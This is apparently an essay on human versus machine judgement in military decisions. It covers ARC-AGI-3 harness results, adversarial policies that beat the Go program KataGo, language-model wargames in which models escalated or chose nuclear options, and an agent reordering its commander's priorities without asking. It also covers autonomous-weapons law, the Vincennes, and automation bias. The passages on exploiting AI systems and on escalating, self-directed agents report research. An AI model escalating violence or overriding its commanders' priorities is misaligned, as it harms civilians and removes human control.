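In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation so that the important points remain available.

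| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run (about $19,000 versus $26,000), presumably because the model repeated less work.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed old context. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but a harness built around knowledge of the test was not. Results from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate his objection to custom harnesses. With a hand-designed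 harness, the model scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score still rose a great deal, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer to the machine in a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

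On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It also developed a compact notation to record where objects were and which moves should come next. So people no longer have a general advantage in working out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, at least in this kind of game.

ARC Prize itself acknowledges limits to the result. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. An air-defence crew may have to choose its goal, for example whether to protect the ship or let a doubtful aircraft pass, while other people try to mislead it.

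Models can also become good at a *type* of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private test of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common rules before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This was one small test of a model older than Astra, but it suggests checking whether a situation is new to the model as well as to the people who designed the test.

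### An opponent who studies the machine

Experiments with the board game Go are a good test of Sharkey's claim that an enemy would learn to trick an autonomous weapon. Players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player who surrounds a group of the opponent's stones captures it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

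The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the repaired version. It exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was often above 99% until about one move before it lost the ring.

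This second adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 positions examined per move. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary, because it was poor at ordinary Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

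KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against each defence and let the defended programs examine 65,536 positions per move.

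| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it | 42% |
| A transformer, a different type of neural network | 78% |

All three adversaries used some version of the ring. People see little difference between the versions and can easily tell a beginner how to avoid them, but the programs did not apply what they learned from one version to the next.

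The defences made attacks harder. One adversary beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the old and new designs greatly reduced the original attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, though they had not achieved this.

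These results support Sharkey's claim. A system can be better than every human in normal play and still lose repeatedly to someone who has found one weakness. A real enemy would have some disadvantages compared with the researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging opponent, because an army can change its software and will try to keep copies away from the enemy. But secrecy gives limited protection. The human expert needed no access to KataGo's internals, and the adversarial program won a few games against two other superhuman programs without having trained on them.

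He also expected a person in the loop to notice when a weapon behaved strangely. A Go player watching KataGo might well see the danger to the ring, since even amateurs understand it. But the program would show a 99% chance of winning, and the person would have to trust their own reading of the board over that of a program that normally beats them.

### Entries that depend on the machine

The old entries need a separate answer for each kind of machine.

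| Ability | Programmed automation | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Responding quickly | Machine advantage | Depends on the system, since long reasoning or search takes time |
| Calculating exactly | Machine advantage | No guarantee unless conventional code does the sum |
| Repeating a task identically | Machine advantage | Only partly for language models |
| Reasoning inductively | Human advantage | No general human advantage |
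| Improvising | Human advantage | Machines match people in closed games, but open-ended situations remain uncertain |
| Withstanding an enemy who adapts | No machine advantage shown | No machine advantage shown |

The last row was not on the 1951 list, but in a war it affects the value of every other row. A programmed weapon applies its rule perfectly even after an enemy has worked it out. A learned system may handle far more situations, but its developers may not know about a weakness until somebody exploits it. The Go results show that a beginner might see through a trick that beats the machine, although people have weaknesses too and the results don't show that soldiers are hard to deceive. A navy should therefore test its software against people who are trying to make it fail, and test it again after each repair.

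## Judgement as prediction and as the weighing of aims

A captain with an unidentified aircraft on the screen has to estimate how likely it is to be hostile. The captain must also decide how bad it would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft or let a hostile one through. Both count as "judgement" in the lists of human strengths, although a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

The invented costs used earlier to compare a crew with a machine show how the two abilities combine. Firing at a friendly aircraft cost 100 and missing a hostile one cost 20. If p is the chance that the aircraft is hostile, holding fire has an expected cost of 20p and firing has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). Firing is therefore the better choice when:

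p > 100 ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 0.83

If the harm of missing a hostile aircraft were rated at 70, the threshold would fall to 100 ÷ 170, or about 0.59. Two captains could agree that an aircraft has a 70% chance of being hostile and still act differently because they rate the harms differently. Better radar might improve the 70% estimate, but it wouldn't help them choose between harm ratings of 20 and 70.

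### Goldfarb and Lindsay's four parts of a decision

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay base their account of military AI on this difference. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data is information about the world. Prediction fills in missing information from the available data, so it includes recognising a truck in a picture as well as forecasting where the truck will go. Judgement is deciding what is valuable and how much, and action is carrying out the choice. For the captain, these are the radar echoes, the 70%, the two costs and the launch.

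*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents an economic model in which "judgement" means working out the payoffs of a choice. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. An officer's skill at reading an enemy's intentions counts as prediction in this model, though most people would call it good judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has mainly made prediction cheaper. When the price of one good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheap bread increases the demand for butter. In the same way, cheaper prediction increases the demand for data and judgement. If a patrol can tell only that something is moving in a valley at night, one standing order may be enough. Once software can distinguish an ambulance, a fuel truck and a bus with two fighters aboard, the commander has to decide what to do about each.

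The effect on an army depends on whether commanders can settle the values in advance. If they can, machines apply one judgement to many cases, and control shifts towards senior commanders. Otherwise, people throughout the army have to decide case by case. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer could build into the software. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor still has to choose. They expect decisions in war to be more often like treating diabetes, and think that even junior soldiers will need to understand the politics of what they are doing.

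They sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement is clear in advance | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon attacks the wrong target |
| Judgement is difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

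The risky case is easy to overlook because the order itself may be clear. A weapon ordered to destroy tanks will still try to destroy them when snow has made its images unreliable.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay asks whether war meets eight conditions that favour machine learning, which he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, many recorded examples, clear feedback and slow change. War usually lacks all of these. People also expect AI to speed up war, which would undermine the slow change that AI needs. Lindsay thinks war may more easily meet the condition that some errors are tolerable, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He therefore expects AI to be most useful in the parts of an army that most resemble a civilian office.

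One of the eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning from broad background knowledge. This condition is now dated, because language models have since solved research-level mathematics problems. The shortage of examples from real wars is harder to overcome, and an enemy can make it worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to poison data, adopt tactics that nobody has recorded, and present targets that are morally harder to attack.

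Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. The bread-and-butter argument supports only part of this conclusion. An army that can make predictions easily will need more judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. But the argument doesn't show that people must supply that judgement, because cheaper bread also increases the demand for margarine, a substitute for butter.

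An army may also need more judgement than its people have time to give. An article by Lindsay, republished by Georgia Tech (2026), quotes a Washington Post report that American forces, with some help from AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. One person weighing those targets in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, and they had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the real time per target may have been much longer. The growing value of judgement gives commanders a reason to make time for it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

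### Models that propose aims

In 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay published their account, few people had used a program that could draft a campaign plan. Lindsay later counted such programs as prediction too, because they generate text statistically. In his example of the limit of prediction, a forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet or carrying it.

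A language model will readily recommend the umbrella, though. If it has records of someone complaining about wet shoes, the recommendation may be good, because the model has predicted the person's preference as well as the weather. Similarly, a model trained on staff papers can predict how a planner would rank ten targets, and the ranking will contain trade-offs between military gain, risk and harm to civilians. So calling the output a "prediction" is accurate but no longer shows that a person made those trade-offs.

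In an example from his 2026 article, Lindsay describes how the American military uses Anthropic's Claude with Maven to help planners "sort the information and decide on targets and priorities". Deciding priorities partly means judging what is worth more. Yet Lindsay keeps the original division. He thinks people make the judgements that matter because they have preferences, values and commitments, and AI systems "intrinsically do not".

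Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, sees more of a threat to that division. She considers agents, systems built around a language model that can plan, use tools and check their own results. Suppose a commander tells an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. It may break the order into smaller goals, such as watching the area, identifying threats and arranging interceptions. When a new radar track appears, the agent can reorder those goals without asking anyone.

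The commander chose the overall aim, but the order did not settle whether identifying the new track should come before guarding an airfield. Davidovic argues that this kind of initiative and interpretation makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of an attack where such agents work. She admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them, but she cites the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which includes plans to develop agents for battle management.

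Her example suggests that people can't easily keep all the weighing of aims to themselves just by setting the top-level aim. Developers could require an agent to ask before it changes its priorities, but the commander would then lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Lindsay has a better argument for the limits of prediction in *The More Dismal Science* (2024). A state in a dispute may want more military power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but it cannot fully achieve all of these at once. For example, a new weapon kept secret may help to win a war but cannot deter one. Theories of bargaining can show what each choice would lead to, but they take the state's priorities as given, and more data about the dispute will not supply those priorities.

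He also writes that the hardest judgements, about what is worth killing and dying for, are ones "that AI cannot make". A model can produce an answer to such a question, so the claim is more convincing if it is about authority, in which case it would still hold for a better model. A country's citizens and leaders may disagree about what the country wants, and a model's answer does not settle this because the model can only predict or propose a compromise.

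Estimating outcomes and weighing aims are still different tasks, but now that language models exist, we can no longer assume that machines do the first and people the second.

### Experts, formulas and forecasts

Researchers can score predictions against what happened, and psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas this way since the mid-twentieth century. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as recovery from mental illness or reoffending after prison. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

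William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

The formulas were often very simple, and part of their advantage was consistency. A formula gives each fact the same weight every time, while a clinician may reach different conclusions about the same file on different days or give too much weight to one vivid detail. Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to do so too often, because many unusual details affect the outcome less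 than a broken leg does.

Forecasting world events is a harder test, since the relevant facts are scattered through news reports and nobody has a ready-made formula. ForecastBench, a test introduced in 2024, puts questions about future events to language models, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its researchers use the Brier score, which for a single question is:

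(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects early results in which superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best language model 0.136 when it could not see other people's forecasts. The model did worse than both groups, but not much worse. A forecaster would get the same three scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 69%, 65% and 63%.

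Professional forecasters still had a clear advantage over bots early in 2025. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which announced its first-quarter results under the title "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". By November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The developers were testing their own product, and failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. Still, the claim that people are much better forecasters is now a weak reason for keeping humans in control.

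A captain's estimate differs from these questions in ways that could favour either side. The captain may have less than a minute, which hurts people more than software, and an enemy may be trying to mislead both. The captain also needs to know what will happen if the ship fires and if it doesn't. Only one of these outcomes occurs, so nobody can fully check the comparison afterwards. A navy also has few such encounters to learn from, whereas the formulas Meehl studied came from fields with many similar cases.

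### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Weighing aims has no equivalent of the Brier score, so researchers have compared what people and models choose in the same invented crisis. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play in teams in a wargame about a clash between the United States and China, and then had language models simulate the teams.

People and models broadly agreed on many actions. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts in a game that offered no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) adds that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also played much the same way whether they had to represent pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so they were a poor substitute for a group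 of people who disagree.

Those models are now old, and most of the other research has no human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models ran invented countries during a 14-day crisis. They could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five escalated, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they did so. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had newer models lead opposing states in a nuclear crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

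Jensen and colleagues tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every version of a scenario five times and shuffled the options each time.

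The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Google's Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%, and also the most likely to use nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

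A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An adviser who recommended a conventional threat three times out of five and the use of force the other two would not seem to have a firm view. The researchers set the temperature to 1, and a lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent, but choosing the most likely answer every time would only hide how close the alternatives were.

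Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise than to decide. Games in which officers consult a model would be closer to practice than games in which the model decides. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, discuss wargames with language models in army staff work and call the tools' true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored".

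### What a game can show about proportionality

The aggressive choices do not show that models would cause too much harm to civilians, because escalation and proportionality are different. A small strike can be disproportionate if it destroys a radio and kills a family, and a large conventional attack on an armoured column in the desert may be lawful. Most of these games did not ask players to weigh a stated number of expected civilian deaths against a stated military gain.

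Proportionality involves both kinds of judgement. Suppose a strike would kill a family of eight if they were at home next to the target, and there is a 25% chance that they are. The expected number of deaths is two. An army can check such estimates over many strikes if it investigates the results honestly. Software might well make these estimates more accurately than people. Deciding whether two expected deaths are excessive for destroying that target requires weighing aims, and no later investigation can show whether the decision was right.

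A game could still measure how people and models weigh deaths against the aim of an attack. Researchers might describe one attack to forty officers and several models, raise the expected number of deaths step by step, and record the number at which each refuses. They could then reword the case and repeat the test. An officer or model that accepted six deaths in one wording but only two in another would not be applying a stable standard, so it would be unfair to repeat the test only on the models.

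Suppose the officers stopped at anywhere from one to fifteen deaths, and a model always stopped at six. The model would be more consistent than the officers as a group and within their range, but the game could not show that six was right. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their scenarios had no correct answers, and they say they cannot tell from their design whether treating two countries differently is a mistake or a sensible response to different circumstances. If a study finds that models are more aggressive than experts, the difference counts as a fault only for someone who already trusts the experts.

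Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder in a game than in a war. It is not clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

### The Vincennes

The best-known case of human misjudgement in this field is an error of estimation. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

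The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One had earlier reported a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought that stress had contributed, along with "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members unconsciously fitted the information to the attack they expected.

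A later explanation puts less blame on the crew. The system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number may have passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have received correct data for a different aircraft. If so, that person may have read the data correctly, and the fault lay largely in how the ship's systems presented them.

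On either account, the captain acted on a false belief about the aircraft. If an F-14 had been diving at the ship, firing might have been a reasonable way to weigh the danger to his crew. The shootdown is therefore strong evidence that people under pressure can estimate badly, but very little evidence about how well they weigh aims. Lindsay mentions it among earlier examples of the worry about automation bias. It is an awkward example, because on the Navy's account the crew would have done better to trust the machine.

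A program that read the altitude directly would have detected that the aircraft was climbing, but it would still have had to interpret a missing radio reply, a possible military signal and a departure from a shared airport, all during a gunfight. As Sharkey points out in reply to arguments from human error, the fact that people fail at a task does not show that a machine would do it better.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

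Arkin, the roboticist who used the Vincennes in 2014 to argue that robots might one day follow the law better than soldiers, also cited a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq as evidence of human failure. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10% reported having mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily.

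His remedy was a program he called an ethical governor, which would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. But if the weapon has misclassified a farmer as a fighter, the governor will check the attack as one on a fighter and detect no violation. Someone also has to specify how much civilian harm is too much.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued more broadly in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who is calm and compassionate and understands the situation. Real soldiers stereotype, tire, panic and cling to first impressions. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in 2024, as did Marta Bo in a separate article, and Heller answered them in 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

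Under Heller's test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks weapons may pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. The test addresses Sharkey's point because it requires evidence about the weapon, not just evidence that soldiers make mistakes.

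Schwarz and Renic objected that developers train and test such systems on limited and sometimes unsuitable data. Bo added that an accuracy rate measured on one set of cases may not hold in new circumstances. Heller replied that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can prepare them for everything, and that developers can train machines on far more situations. Machines also don't need to be prepared for the fear of death, which no army can realistically reproduce in training.

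The number of training situations matters less than Heller suggests. The Go program KataGo had trained on far more games than any person could play, and it still lost to a trick that amateurs understand. Maven was worse than soldiers at identifying tanks in early 2024, so by Heller's test an army could not have let it choose tanks to attack. He might fairly answer that his argument is about what machines will become.

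Bo also doubted that anyone could make the comparison properly, because there are few statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller pointed to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. These help, but shooting accurately is a different skill from choosing the right person to shoot. To apply Heller's test, an army would need to know how often its own soldiers misidentify people in the same conditions, and armies have been slow to collect or publish such figures.

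The most important disagreement is over what the law requires. Bo wrote that distinction and proportionality take more than recognising and classifying objects. Heller answered that the law mostly relies on things anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and someone who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or a white flag. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

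This answer works well for many soldiers in uniform but less well for the wars Suchman had in mind, in which fighters dress like civilians. It also helps little with proportionality, since no visible sign marks the point at which expected harm becomes excessive. In the 2025 article, Heller defends his view of the law with examples about distinction and surrender, and mentions proportionality only in passing.

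Schwarz and Renic also objected that machines have no conception of the value of a life. Heller asked how this would lead to more deaths, and said that if machines killed fewer civilians he could see no moral case against them. But the objection may not be about the number of deaths, in which case showing that machines kill fewer civilians would not answer it.

Bo's last point was that armies mostly combine people with machines, so asking which is better does not address the choice they actually face. Heller agreed that the combinations need study, though he noted that Ukraine had begun to use some weapons in place of soldiers. He wants people in the loop only if the machines cannot be trusted. An army could find out whether to trust machines to identify a tank by testing people and machines on the same pictures, but no such test would settle how many deaths a target is worth.

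## What supervising a machine does to the human part

In many weapons, the machine does the work and a person supervises it, whereas most of the comparisons so far treat the two as working alone. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The person sets goals for the machine, watches it and intervenes when needed. An officer who used to identify aircraft and now watches software identify them has a new task, and may get worse at the old one. The Fitts list, read literally, leaves out both changes because it treats the person as having handed over some tasks and kept the rest.

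### The warnings in the 1951 report

The report that introduced the Fitts list already contained this objection. De Winter and Dodou quote several passages from it that later writers mostly overlooked. Fitts and his co-authors doubted that people could take over from a failed machine. They also wrote that a controller could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. Someone who looks up when an alarm sounds sees where the aircraft are now but doesn't know, for example, that one pilot has just asked to turn back, as someone who had been directing the traffic would.

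They also expected unused skills to fade. A pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might become worse at flying by hand, and one who always used automatic landing equipment might lose the ability to land without it. They therefore wanted operators to have active roles to keep them alert and in practice.

This advice to keep controllers active conflicts with their own list. The list rates machines as better at routine work, so a designer who follows it will tend to remove much of what keeps a controller active. Following the advice will sometimes mean leaving people a task that a machine does better.

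### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make problems with human operators worse instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible, but still leaves them the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

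Taking over by hand requires a skill that fades without practice. When experienced operators change the output of a process, they make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. After years of watching a computer do the job, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. People also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

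People who supervise a machine must also work out what has gone wrong when it fails. People learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A navy that automates identification could also come to lack these skills years later. The first crews to supervise the software would have years of practice at identifying aircraft, so tests with those crews could make the arrangement look safer than it would be ten years later.

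Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from the machine immediately must act with much less understanding.

According to research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a machine effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, like the device in the nuclear-plant example that used up the coolant reserves.

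She thought a more serious problem was that designers install a computer because it decides better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the computer's work quickly enough, so can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for this if it was not good enough for the original task. The argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. But a sailor who has just heard over the radio that a friendly jet is returning can notice that the computer has mislabelled it without redoing any calculation.

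Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

She also thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. If a crew sees 20 contacts in a watch and its software mislabels one in 1,000, the crew will encounter a mistake about once every 50 watches. If the software improves to one mistake in 10,000, that becomes about once every 500 watches, and many sailors will leave the ship without ever seeing one.

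Practice cannot help with a failure that unfolds within a few seconds. For such failures, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Navies can't fully apply this rule to missile defence, because the enemy decides whether to launch a missile.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

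An alert operator may still not look for evidence against the machine's answer. This tendency, called automation bias, led Sharkey to reject weapons that need only a person's approval. He gives no figure for the loss of accuracy in Cummings's Tomahawk experiment, so the loss is hard to weigh against the benefit of correct recommendations.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

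A short introductory course could therefore make a crew more prone to automation bias, at least at first. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also had no chance to work with the same software for months and learn where it went wrong, or get used to it being right.

Trusting the machine too little also causes problems. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. During a large missile attack, a crew that insisted on checking every track could easily fall behind.

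### More automation and harder failures

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also found that people working with a higher degree of automation did better as long as the automation worked and worse when it failed. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a task, or when it moves from describing a situation to deciding what to do. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, summarises the result in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021) as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls", where the height of the tree is the degree of automation.

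They also tended to lose awareness of the situation. Wickens calls this effect weak but statistically significant, and warns that the correlation does not prove that lost awareness caused the poor response to failures. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts also apply here, because the nuclear operators in their study became more aware as automation increased.

One such study used a simplified version of a NASA robotic-arm simulator. Participants steered the arm by hand, with a line on the screen showing the path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with guidance that was always correct, then did six more trials without a fault. In the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

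People did best with the autopilot while it worked and worst when it failed. The line alone improved performance in normal operation and did very little harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people who were still steering had to keep watching where the arm was going. For air defence, this would favour software that displays a track's projected path over software that acts on it, if the crew have time to use the display.

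A second experiment, by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues, tested a way to reduce the fall. They asked 48 people with experience of air traffic control to use software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of perfect advice, the software recommended a move that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a display showing the aircraft from the side, so they could see heights as well as map positions.

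Performance dropped a lot at the first failure, but much less among those with the side view, which let them check the advice against the original data. Wickens suggests that such displays could be a "free lunch", since this one also helped slightly in normal operation. He acknowledges that no one has yet run the complete experiment, which would also include failures at a lower degree of automation. A missile crew would also need time to look at a second display.

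Worse failures are not always a reason to automate less. Let r be the share of cases in which the automation is right, a the operator's success rate in those cases, and b the success rate when it is wrong. The overall success rate is:

r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose operators with a guidance line succeed 90% of the time when the software is right and 80% when it is wrong, while operators with an autopilot succeed 98% and 30% of the time. With these invented figures, the autopilot is better overall if the software is right in more than about 86% of cases. If failing to catch a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as the other failures, that threshold rises to about 98%. An enemy who learns to deceive the software can push its accuracy below either threshold without changing anything on the operator's screen.

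### Losing a skill

The robotic-arm study covered only a few hours. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for effects over months in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four medical centres in Poland had introduced AI software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did *without* the software in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

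The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. They were experienced and still did some examinations without the software, so the kind of occasional practice Bainbridge suggested may not be enough to preserve a skill.

Because the study was observational, other explanations are possible. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The figures also don't show whether patients were better off overall, since the software may have found more growths than the doctors missed without it. A loss of skill matters most for people who might suddenly have to work without the machine, such as the crew of a ship under attack. A hospital can often postpone an examination when its software fails.

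### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Sharkey used two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system as an example of what happens when people have only a short time to veto an attack, but the accidents fit that description less well than he suggests. He dated them to 2004 and wrote that three pilots died, but they happened in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and one of the three dead was a navigator.

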